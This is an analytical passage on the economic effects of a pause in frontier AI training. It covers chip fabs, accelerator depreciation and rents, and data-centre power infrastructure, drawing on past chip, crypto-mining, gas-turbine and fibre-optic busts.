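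The timing of Intel's cuts fits the cost of stopping at each stage. Intel cancelled Magdeburg before the main construction had begun, slowed Ohio while it was building the shell, and left Fab 42 empty before any tools arrived. One company's cuts also need not reduce the world's capacity, since TSMC was expanding while Intel was cutting back. People remember Chang's decision because it worked, but a company that spends through a downturn is left with idle fabs if demand does not return.

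### Did chipmakers stop developing new technology?

Development seems to have slowed much less than construction. The Factbook reports that research spending by American chip companies rose as a share of sales in 2001 and 2002, and that it tends to stay high whatever happens to annual sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association lobbies for public support for research, so it has a reason to emphasise this. A rising share is also weak evidence, because the share rises whenever sales fall faster than research spending. If sales drop by a third and research spending drops by a fifth, the share rises by a fifth.

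TSMC's 2001 accounts are better evidence because they record actual spending. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were 31% higher than a year earlier, mainly because of research on advanced technology and the cost of starting up a new 300 mm fab.

Makers of logic chips, which do calculations, cut their equipment spending by 26% in 2009 but concentrated on upgrading to the next generation, according to SiliconIndia's *Semiconductor manufacturing equipment spending drops 46 Percent in 2009*. Semiconductor Digest reports that SEMI expected most companies in 2010 to keep upgrading the technology in existing fabs instead of building new ones. A year earlier, SEMI had expected 19 fab projects to start or resume in 2010, including five shells where work had been delayed.

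If chipmakers did the same in a pause, the number of wafers might stop growing while the amount of computing on each wafer continued to rise. Latent capacity would then keep growing, but more slowly. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October call with investors, the company expects to begin trial production of its next major technology, A14, in 2027 and volume production in 2028. TSMC also says more customers are helping to develop A14 than helped with the current 2-nanometre generation at the same stage. A one-year pause would probably not stop work so close to production, especially since phone makers also want better chips.

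Toolmakers might be less able than chipmakers to withstand a downturn. Applied Materials, one of the largest, gained market share in 2009 even though its revenue fell 38%, and the number of toolmakers with equipment sales above $1 billion fell from six to three. Toolmakers depend on chipmakers' capital spending, so a long fall in that spending would leave them less money to develop the next generation of machines.

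### Why a pause could be different

Past downturns affected many kinds of product, and chip sales took two to four years to pass their old peak. A pause would mainly affect AI chips and would last as long as governments chose. The most advanced fabs now depend heavily on AI chips. High-performance computing provided 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Four advanced generations of technology, from 7 nanometres down to 2, accounted for 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue.

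High-performance computing also includes processors for ordinary servers and personal computers, so 68% is an upper limit on the share from accelerators. TSMC put AI accelerators alone at somewhat under 20% of its revenue in 2025, and that share has probably risen since. Other chips used alongside accelerators in data centres add to the revenue from AI.

Accelerator orders would fall by more than accelerator use, for the same reason that tool sales fall by more than chip sales. Suppose owners have 100 accelerators, use 33 of them for frontier training and research, and plan to double the total within a year. Without a pause, they buy 100 more. In a broad pause, the other uses double from 67 to 134, so owners buy only 34. Orders fall by two-thirds, even though frontier work was only a third of use. In the second year, the other uses double again to 268 and owners buy 134, so the drop in orders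 is severe but short if inference keeps doubling.

If all of TSMC's high-performance computing revenue came from accelerators, a two-thirds fall in accelerator revenue would cut the company's total revenue by 45% in the first year, about as bad as its worst quarter in 2001. If accelerators provided 20% of total revenue, the loss would be 13%. Long-term purchase contracts would spread either loss over more time. The same fabs could make smartphone chips, but smartphone orders would have to triple to make up for the 45% loss, which is very unlikely.

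TSMC would probably stay profitable even if its revenue fell by 45%, but it would struggle to pay for its current expansion. It earned $46.7 billion in revenue in the third quarter, and its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, was 58.7%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). If revenue fell by 45% and costs stayed the same, its operating profit would drop from about $27 billion a quarter to about $6 billion, less than half its third-quarter capex of $13.8 billion. It would have more cash to spend than that, because its costs include depreciation, an accounting charge for tools it has already paid for. It also has savings and could borrow.

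Memory makers would be more exposed, because much of their recent growth comes from higher prices. WSTS forecasts that memory sales will rise from $230 billion in 2025 to $1,023 billion in 2026, partly because of higher prices, according to Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026). Prices can fall much faster than companies can close fabs. In 2023, memory sales fell by 29% although DRAM capacity grew slightly. A pause that ended the shortage could cut memory makers' sales by hundreds of billions of dollars without reducing capacity at first, but they would have less money for new fabs.

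In 2019, spending on logic chips rose while spending on memory fell, but a pause would reduce orders for advanced chips of both kinds at once. The rest of the chip market is too small to make up the difference. WSTS expects memory and logic to account for almost 86% of world chip sales in 2027.

### What chipmakers are building now

A pause would start in the middle of a building boom. According to SEMI (2026), chipmakers bought $48.8 billion of equipment in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2000. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion of its 2026 capital spending budget by the end of September. In October it kept that budget at $60–64 billion and said it would spend more in 2026–28 than in the previous three years.

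TSMC said it was too early to give a spending figure for 2027. Analysts expect $75 billion on average, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. The company is building and equipping around 20 fabs at once, compared with four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. On the October call, TSMC counted nearly 25 construction projects, probably including packaging plants, which join finished chips together. TSMC tied the spending to customer demand, including from AI agents.

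A pause would affect these projects differently because they are at different stages. TSMC has finished the shell of its second Arizona fab and is installing tools, with production due in the third quarter of 2027, so it would almost certainly finish that one. It has also added a fab for 3-nanometre chips in Tainan, Taiwan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028. It could leave that building as a shell if customers cancelled orders before the tools arrived. It is still evaluating sites in Texas and could drop them at almost no cost.

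If TSMC behaved as it did in 2001 and 2009, after a one-year pause it would still have nearly all the fabs it is now equipping, and would probably have new technology ready on time. The largest reduction would be in the fabs it would otherwise have started during the pause, which customers would notice about three years later. Chang could invest in 2009 because he was confident that demand would return. In a pause without a firm end date, TSMC would have to guess what governments would do, and waiting to buy the tools would look more attractive.

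The type of pause could matter as much as its length. A hardwired pause would keep fabs open and their engineers in practice, even over ten years, because chipmakers would still be making inference-only chips. A ban that removed orders would give chipmakers much less reason to keep their fabs open or retain their engineers.

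## What happens to AI chips that lose their main use?

Chips that lose their main use can lose much of their price within a year, even though they still work. The closest precedent is cryptocurrency mining, which drove up demand for Nvidia's graphics cards until mining collapsed in 2018 and again in 2022. Each time, Nvidia's gaming revenue, which included many cards sold to miners, fell by about half from a year earlier.

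### The first mining collapse

Miners keep a cryptocurrency's records in return for new coins. Ethereum, the currency most GPU miners chose, used proof of work, in which computers raced to guess an answer to a numerical puzzle. The owner of the first computer to find one received the coins. Gaming GPUs suited the puzzle because they make many guesses at once and have fast memory.

In 2018 the price of ether fell from about $1,400 in January to under $100 in December, and miners stopped buying graphics cards. Nvidia's revenue fell from $3.18 billion to $2.21 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2019 (NVIDIA, 2019). Its gaming revenue fell by 46% to $954 million.

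Much of the damage came from unsold cards that distributors and shops had already bought from Nvidia. In NVIDIA's *NVDA Q4 2019 Earnings Call*, finance chief Colette Kress said the company had cut shipments to let them clear their excess stock, which she expected to take until about April. A shop with three months of unsold cards can sell at its usual rate for three months without ordering more, so a manufacturer's sales can fall much further than its customers' purchases. Distributors were still clearing stock around the middle of 2019, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Releases Q4 FY2020 Earnings*. Nvidia's revenue recovered to $3.11 billion in the quarter to January 2020 (NVIDIA, 2020), still slightly less than before the fall. Besides mining, Nvidia also blamed weaker demand in its other markets.

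Investors had little warning because Nvidia had not told them how much it depended on miners. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) found that Nvidia had failed to disclose that mining was a significant part of its growth in gaming revenue during two quarters of the earlier boom. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty, according to NYU Law. Today, outsiders likewise can only estimate how much of the demand for accelerators comes from frontier training.

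### Ethereum's switch in 2022

The second collapse came on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum changed to proof of stake, as Tom's Hardware reported that day in *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022). Under this method, the network chooses who checks transactions from among people who have deposited coins, so there is no puzzle for GPUs to solve.

Ethereum miners could move to other currencies that still used proof of work, but those were much smaller. Each pays out a roughly fixed number of coins however many people mine it, so each new miner reduces everyone else's share. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) expected profits on the alternatives to plummet, leaving only miners with the most efficient cards and cheapest power. Within a day of the Merge, PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) declared GPU mining dead.

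Roughly 20 million GPUs had been mining Ethereum, using 23 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, according to a personal blog post, *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022). That is about 130 watts per card, which is plausible for a gaming card tuned for mining. Nobody knows how many cards reached the second-hand market. Large miners could use some of their cards for other kinds of computing, while small miners were more likely to sell or scrap theirs, according to Hashrate Index (2022).

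Graphics card prices had fallen well before Ethereum's switch. PC Gamer reported that many cards had halved in price since the beginning of 2022. Hashrate Index reported that many miners had sold their cards over the summer to get ahead of the others, and it expected prices to fall another 15% to 50% by the end of the year. Cao's *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to ‘lowest level’* reports that prices in China were already at their "lowest level", but also blames a general fall in cryptocurrencies and a Chinese crackdown on Bitcoin. Other miners kept running their cards until the last hours, perhaps because Ethereum's developers had delayed the change for years.

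Nvidia's gaming revenue was $1.57 billion in the quarter to October 2022, down 51% from a year earlier, according to CRN's *Nvidia*. The company said in its *NVDA Q3 2023 Earnings Call* that it had again sold less to its partners to reduce their stock. Its chips made only for mining had brought in only $105 million a year earlier and now earned almost nothing, according to Jon Peddie Research. Gaming revenue recovered to about $2.9 billion within a year.

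Nvidia's total revenue fell by only 17% because its data-centre sales grew by 31% to $3.83 billion. A pause would hit data-centre sales themselves, and gaming is now far too small to make up for the loss.

### What AI companies could reuse

Mining cards were of little use for training large AI models, even though Nvidia made both the cards and the chips used for training. The RTX 3080, a popular card, usually has 10 gigabytes of memory, while the H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, has 80. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up about 40 gigabytes when each parameter uses two bytes, and training it requires several times that much. Splitting a model across many cards also requires fast links. Connections between H100s in the same server carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, but miners often connected each card through a link that carried about one gigabyte a second or less, which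 was enough for mining because each card could work on its own.

Nvidia's software licence was another obstacle. It bars companies from using gaming cards in data centres for most purposes but allows blockchain work such as mining. Bitcoin mining machines were even less useful, because their chips can do only the mining calculation.

CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, began by mining Ethereum in 2017. After the 2018 crypto crash it started renting out GPUs for other work, such as rendering images. The research group EleutherAI used 96 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips at CoreWeave to train GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model released in 2022. CoreWeave could apply its experience of running thousands of GPUs to AI, but it had to buy different GPUs.

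Core Scientific, a large American Bitcoin miner, had valuable assets in its sites and their power. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and emerged in January 2024. That June it agreed to house CoreWeave's GPUs under 12-year contracts, beginning with about 200 megawatts. It had to clear out mining machines and install better cooling and backup power, but it already had the grid connections and people who knew the sites. CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific in 2025 for about $9 billion, but its shareholders rejected the deal.

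IREN, an Australian Bitcoin miner with sites in Canada and Texas, took a similar route. In November 2025 it signed a five-year, $9.7 billion contract to provide Microsoft with computing in Texas, and agreed to buy $5.8 billion of new GPUs and related equipment for it. That equipment, which IREN did not have as a miner, will cost about 60% of the contract's value.

Miners also found uses other than AI for their electricity. DSHR's Blog (2022) estimated that Ethereum's switch away from mining saved only about 35% of the electricity Ethereum mining had consumed, because miners moved most of the power to Bitcoin.

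Accelerators should keep more of their value in a pause than graphics cards did after Ethereum mining ended, because inference is a large second use, while the other coins those cards could mine had tiny markets. But fewer other buyers could use accelerators, because most H100s need a special server that draws around 10 kilowatts, while millions of people can put a used gaming card in a home computer.

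### How AI accelerators age

An AI chip can stop being useful because it breaks, because it costs too much to run, or because a newer chip would make better use of the space it takes up.

The best-known evidence on how often AI chips fail comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days and traced about 220 of them to faulty GPUs or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault each year. The permanent loss is probably much lower, because engineers can clear many faults by restarting or repairing a machine. Failures could become more common as chips age, but some very old chips are still in use. Nvidia's V100, which is nearly ten years old, can still run some medium-sized language models, and sellers now charge about $200 extra for the version with more memory, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты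 Nvidia* (2026).

Bitcoin miners share a fixed reward, so when rivals install more efficient machines, older ones soon earn less than their electricity costs and go out of use. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) puts the machines' economic life at 16 months, although miners spread the cost over five years in their accounts, and predicts the same problem for AI chips.

Power costs weaken the comparison with Bitcoin. The table assumes that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the server and cooling double each chip's power use. It measures each chip's work by Nvidia's figure for its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often use for training. The A100 rent is a September 2024 American price from TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs*, and the other rents are August 2026 prices from UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026).

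| Chip (year introduced) | Electricity for the same work (H100 = 1) | Electricity per hour | Rent per hour | Electricity as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 1.8 | $0.06 | $1.25 | 5% |
| H100 (2022) | 1.0 | $0.11 | Almost $3 | 4% |
| B200 (2024) | 0.6 | $0.16 | $5.50–5.80 | 3% |

An H100's rent would have to fall by about 96% before it no longer covered the chip's electricity. Staff, repairs and space add to the running cost, but even if the total were 50 cents an hour, the rent could fall by more than 80% before the owner would save money by switching the chip off.

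Newer chips can still displace older ones where power is scarce. A site that cannot get more electricity could do about 60% more work by replacing its H100s with B200s. The owner might then move the H100s to another site or scrap them, but total compute would rise either way. If a pause reduced deliveries of new chips, owners would have less reason to remove the old ones.

### The dispute over accounting lives

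Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming a longer life for the same chip therefore raises reported profits.

The biggest American cloud and AI companies now assume that servers last five or six years, up from three or four (Cooper 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). In early 2025, however, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly. Around the same time, Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which added $2.6 billion to its 2025 earnings (Mint, *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*). Among smaller companies, CoreWeave assumes six years (Bizety, *GPU Depreciation*, citing CoreWeave's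 filing), while the French cloud company Scaleway assumes three (ARPU).

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argues that AI chips have an economic life of only two to three years. He estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Cooper is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Two companies with the same server can plan to replace it at different times, and one that sells early should deduct the expected sale price from the cost it depreciates. Mistakes also come to light eventually, as when Amazon took a charge of about $920 million for retiring some equipment early. Rajgopal reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes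 Stephen Balaban, who runs the neocloud Lambda, as saying that critics who expected owners to throw GPUs out after five years were "completely wrong", but it asks whether he is giving his industry too much credit for that.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rajgopal points out that an old chip that still works does not prove that the accounting was right or that the investment paid off. A pause could greatly widen the gap between a chip's usefulness and its financial return, because a chip could earn far too little to repay its owner and still be available for training when the pause ended.

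Long accounting lives also depend on old chips having a second use. SiliconANGLE (2025) argued that chips would move from training to inference as newer ones arrived, and expected accounting lives to shorten only from six years to five. That move is normally gradual, but a broad pause would send all training chips to inference at once, including the newest.

### What rents show

Rents measure more directly what a chip is worth to users. This table shows the hourly price of an H100 from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite combines prices from many cloud companies and gives the most weight to hyperscalers, which helps explain why it is higher than the price customers negotiate for a one-year contract.

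| Period | Composite price | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Over the two years to October 2025, the composite fell by about 34% a year and the midpoint of the one-year range by about 24% a year. Demand for AI grew quickly throughout, but Nvidia also delivered many more chips. Amazon cut the price of some GPU services by up to 45% in June 2025, according to ARPU.

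The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, arrived. The report attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents and image and video generation, and to higher memory prices, which made servers more expensive and led some companies to delay new clusters. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has an interest in a busy market, but other sources also found rising prices.

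Rents kept rising through most of 2026. Two news reports give different figures for H100 rents from the same analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They rose by 54% between January and October according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, but by 35% according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Both report that rents for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, more than doubled. In November some rents fell as suppliers discounted unsold servers, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, but the main price indexes stayed fairly stable, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*.

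The oldest chips held their value less well. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) found that the median advertised rent for GPUs from before 2020 fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, or about 22% a year. The median for chips introduced between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. These comparisons are rough because the companies and GPU models on offer changed over that time.

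Hashrate Index observes that a company is making the same bet twice if it expects rents to hold up and also spreads its chip costs over a long life. Both assumptions fail if customers stop wanting old chips. The 2026 rents are weak evidence for long chip lives during a pause, because buyers that year could not find enough chips of any age.

### Yearly loss of value and of compute

Excluding the 2026 shortage, accelerators seem to lose about 20% to 35% of their value each year. H100 rents fell 24% to 34% a year before the shortage, and rents for the oldest chips fell about 22% a year. Depreciating chips over six or three years implies losing 17% or 33% of the original cost each year. The price of a used H100 fell from $40,000 in late 2023 to between $6,000 and $22,000, according to IntuitionLabs, which is a loss of 21% to 53% a year if the fall took two and a half years. That source is a vendor's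 report with a very wide range, so it deserves less weight than the rents.

Sellers can also ask much more when chips are scarce. In China in September 2026, one seller quoted 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server that rented for at most 85,000 yuan a month, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. A buyer would need 40 months at the highest rent to earn that back, not counting the cost of power or staff. SMM warns that one quote cannot represent the market.

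A broad pause would add a sudden drop in rents to their usual yearly decline. If frontier work uses a third of all accelerators, as assumed earlier, the remaining customers would have to use 50% more compute to keep every chip busy. For that to happen, rents would have to fall by about 24% if the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, or about 56% if it is 0.5. Adding a normal year's loss gives a total fall of roughly 40% to 70% in the first year. Many graphics card prices halved in 2022, which is within that range. Rents could then recover as inference grew, and the yearly loss might slow if fewer new chips arrived to compete.

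Compute would decline much more slowly. If every GPU fault at Meta had permanently destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 9% a year, or 3% if only a third had. With a little added for broken servers and scrapped chips, a plausible range is 3% to 10% a year without replacements. The table leaves out the sudden drop in value at the start of a pause.

| Years | Value left, losing 20% a year | Value left, losing 35% a year | Compute left, losing 3% a year | Compute left, losing 10% a year |
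|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 97% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 27% | 91% | 73% |
| 5 | 33% | 12% | 86% | 59% |

The estimate for compute is less certain than the one for value, because it relies on one company's cluster of nearly new chips over less than two months. It could be too low for five-year-old chips, and a company that stopped paying for repairs would lose more.

Chips that still work may not be ready for frontier training. An owner that needed cash might sell a cluster in small lots to buyers with little use for the fast network that connected the servers. After the pause, a developer that wanted to train a large model would have to collect those chips or buy new ones, then rebuild the network.

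## What happens to power plants, grid connections and data centres built for AI?

The sites that house AI chips would hold up better during a pause than the chips themselves. Accelerators lose perhaps 20% to 35% of their value each year, while a power plant can run for 50 years or more. The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan opened in 1971, and its owner, Holtec, hopes to restart it and run it for at least another 30 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

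Homes and factories can also use electricity from a power plant built for a data centre, if power lines can carry it to them. A data-centre building is less flexible, because few other businesses need so much power and cooling in one place, but it can hold chips for any kind of computing.

These assets are slow to replace because permits and grid connections can take longer than construction. A developer that gave up a site during a pause could need years to get another.

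### Where cancelling is cheap

A data-centre developer starts with land, often paying for an option to buy it later at an agreed price, and then asks the local utility for a grid connection. AEP Ohio, which supplies much of the state, first studies whether its network can handle the extra demand. The study costs the developer between $10,000 and $100,000, according to the law firm Vorys, and a developer that misses a deadline loses its place in the queue.

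Abandoning a data centre project becomes expensive once the developer signs for power. AEP Ohio charges a large data centre for at least 85% of the electricity it signed up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years (Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*). A developer that cancels the project owes an exit fee (OK Energy Today's *Ohio forces data centers to pay for 85% of their electric power*, 2025).

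Some developers build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Connecting to AEP's network can take four to five years, while an on-site gas turbine can start within 12 to 18 months, according to The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026). The institute is a free-market think tank that opposes the tariff, and its turbine estimate assumes that the developer can get a turbine quickly.

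The largest costs of building a data centre come last. The shell, with its cooling, transformers and backup power, costs roughly $10–15 million per megawatt. Servers cost more, at about $29 million per megawatt based on IREN's $5.8 billion order of GPUs and related equipment for about 200 megawatts of computing. The table applies these rough figures to a site with 100 megawatts of computing.

| Stage | Approximate cost | What happens if the developer stops there |
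|---|---|---|
| Land | Small compared with the later stages | It lets the option lapse or sells the site |
| Grid study | Up to $0.1 million | It loses the fee and its place in the queue |
| Power contract | Minimum payments for up to 12 years | It pays an exit fee |
| On-site generation | $100–250 million | It can sell the turbines while they are scarce |
| Shell | $1.0–1.5 billion | It can rent or sell the building to another data-centre company |
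| Servers | $2.9 billion | It can rent or sell them at a falling price |

A developer that stops when the shell is ready has spent only about a third of the total. As with fabs, a pause would probably leave some finished buildings empty. A developer that had already bought the servers would have good reason to switch them on.

### The gas-power bust after 2001

The United States has already gone through a sudden loss of demand for new power plants. In the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and independent companies rushed to build natural gas plants. Sansom and Schaal, in *Why it happened?*, count plans for 380 gigawatts of new capacity when the country had about 750. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) A federal investigation into the energy trader Enron began in October 2001, and the company collapsed in an accounting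 scandal. Within six months of the investigation's start, companies had dropped almost a quarter of the planned capacity.

The US power industry finished much of what it had started building. It added 58 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2002 and 48 in 2003, the two largest yearly additions to that point, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Slower Growth for U.S. Electricity Generation in 2003* (2004). Power Magazine's *Stressed merchant industry hopes for better days* gives a higher figure of 77 gigawatts for 2002 and shows additions falling to 20 by 2005. The country did not add as much as 30 gigawatts in a year again until 2018, according to CompressorTech2's *Gas-Fired Power Generation Increased In ‘18* (2019).

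Some owners did abandon plants partway through construction. Capacity under construction fell by 38% from a peak of 113 gigawatts in May 2002, according to EC&M's *Competition Drives Down the Cost of Electricity*. A speaker in Project Finance's *A new dawn?* estimated a few years later that the south-eastern states probably had 20% to 25% more capacity than the usual figures showed, because those figures left out unfinished and mothballed plants.

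The finished plants stood idle much of the time. Many were combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam. Owners planned to run them 50% to 70% of the time, but they ran only about 34% of the time in 2003, according to EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011), partly because gas became expensive and electricity demand grew slowly. Cheap shale gas later made them competitive with coal. Average use of combined-cycle plants rose from 35% in 2005 to more than 57% in 2020, according to EIA's *Natural gas combined-cycle plant use varies by region and age* (2021). Many of the companies that built the plants did not survive the decade of weak demand, but EIA also reports that about half of the combined-cycle capacity operating in 2022 dated from 2000–2006.

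Turbine makers did much worse. In the boom they had sold more than 60 gigawatts a year, rationed space in their factories and taken non-refundable deposits from customers reserving turbines, according to *Footnote to History*, an account of the turbine business that Siemens bought from Westinghouse. In July 2002, GE (2002) forecast that its American gas-turbine orders and shipments would fall by 80% or more within two years. It announced about 2,500 job cuts, or 7% of its power division's staff, and warned of more in 2003. It also planned to make wind-turbine blades at a Florida factory that had made generators. Its service business kept growing, because the number of large GE turbines in use had nearly doubled in four years.

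The gas turbine industry shrank again in the 2010s. Worldwide orders, measured in megawatts, fell by 45% between 2012 and 2017, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GT Orders Are Struggling*. GE announced another 12,000 job cuts and prepared for a market as small as 30 gigawatts a year, about half the earlier peak (Turbomachinery Magazine's *Global gas turbine orders could be down by 14% in 2018*).

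Turbine makers therefore had limited capacity when AI companies began looking for power. American generating companies added hardly any gas capacity in 2024, but by mid-2025 they planned to add 18.7 gigawatts of combined-cycle plants by 2028, according to EIA's *Electric generators plan more natural gas-fired capacity after few additions in 2024* (2025). GE Vernova, which took over GE's power business, expected to end 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of turbine orders and reservations. That would take three to four years to build at its planned output of 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026 and 24 from 2028.

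This history fits RobertM's argument that suppliers cut back when they lose a large customer. It also suggests that the cuts can reduce supply long afterwards, since turbines are scarce now partly because their makers shrank twice. In a pause, the present backlog would protect turbine makers for a while, but only if customers kept their orders.

### Unused fibre after 2000

Telecom companies made a similar mistake at about the same time. They expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did, and laid far more optical fibre, the glass strands that carry data as light, than they could use. In June 2001 about 95% of it was idle, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* gave the same estimate in January 2002. Networks had cost $1 million a mile or more to build. The price of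 a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls fell 85%, from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001.

The 95% figure exaggerates how much capacity was ready to use. Unused strands, called dark fibre, carry nothing until a company installs lasers and other electronics at each end. Qwest, one of the largest builders, said that this cost one to two times as much as laying the fibre (Shread, 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). An empty data centre similarly needs servers, which cost about twice as much as the shell.

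Demand for fibre took about five years to begin catching up. Long-distance carriers were putting unused fibre into service by April 2006, according to Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006). Carriers that survived the crash could activate old fibre for a fraction of the cost of digging new trenches. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* gives the resulting cheap bandwidth much of the credit for cloud computing.

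Carriers probably never used some of the fibre. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, believed that carriers never lit much of the fibre from around 2000 because better fibre came on the market. They had often laid four pipes in each trench and filled only one, so they could pull the newer fibre through the empty pipes. This was only the contributor's impression, and they asked others for real data. If it is right, the trenches and pipes kept their value better than the fibre inside them, and the same would probably be true of a data centre's land, grid connection and building.

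The fibre makers shrank, as the turbine makers did. Corning, the largest, cut its workforce by about half between 2000 and 2003 and mothballed a new fibre plant in North Carolina.

### Who pays if the data centres stop using power?

American utilities normally recover the cost of power lines and other approved equipment from all their customers over several decades. If a data centre leaves early, other customers' bills rise unless its contract covers the remaining cost.

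The Ohio tariff tries to put that risk on the data centres. *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (Evans, The Marietta Times, 2026) reports that developers had asked AEP Ohio for about 30 gigawatts, three to four times the 8 to 10.5 gigawatts that all its customers together use at peak times. Under the tariff, which took effect in July 2025, developers must show that they can afford their commitments and make minimum payments for 12 years, including four in which a new site builds up its use. By February 2026, they had signed for only 5.6 gigawatts. AEP Ohio called this a success, but the article also reports that the Ohio Manufacturers' Association contends the original figure was inflated. Either way, most of the requests disappeared once developers had to commit money to them, so a pause that emptied such a queue would cancel far less real construction than the total requested.

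Ordinary customers still carry some of the risk. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* exempts existing data centres and those that signed contracts before the change, at least for now. AEP Ohio has nearly 18 gigawatts of data-centre agreements, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*, so about 12 gigawatts are presumably on older terms. The previous minimum in Ohio was 60%, AEP told PJM, the regional grid operator.

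The contracts are also much shorter than the life of the equipment. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and transformers that last 40 years, and recovers the cost in equal yearly amounts. After 12 years the data centres would have paid at most $300 million. If they then left and nobody replaced them, other customers or the utility's shareholders would have to cover the remaining $700 million. They could have to pay sooner if a neocloud went bankrupt during the pause.

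Minimum payments would probably not persuade a solvent company to give up a site. If a pause halved the power use of a one-gigawatt campus, an 85% minimum would make the owner pay for 350 megawatts it did not use, or about $245 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The campus's servers would cost more than $20 billion at IREN's price and would lose more than $4 billion in value that year. The payment is small compared with that loss, and it keeps a grid connection that could take four or five years to get back.

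### Texas stops new connections

Texas shows how quickly a government can stop approving new data centres. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre project applying to join the state's main grid, and halted approvals until it was complete (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, postponed its first group study of large power users and stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits. The state resumed these in mid-November, but the halt on grid approvals still appeared to be in force on 28 November, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

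KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres might face delays under the order, but that many other projects were not covered. Sites that generate all their own power may be exempt, as may those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Some construction permits also went through despite the September order, until the environmental regulator shut down its automated filing system.

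As in Ohio, the queue was mostly for projects that may never be built. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. In September ERCOT provisionally put 66 gigawatts in its firmest category and left 302 gigawatts out of the first study.

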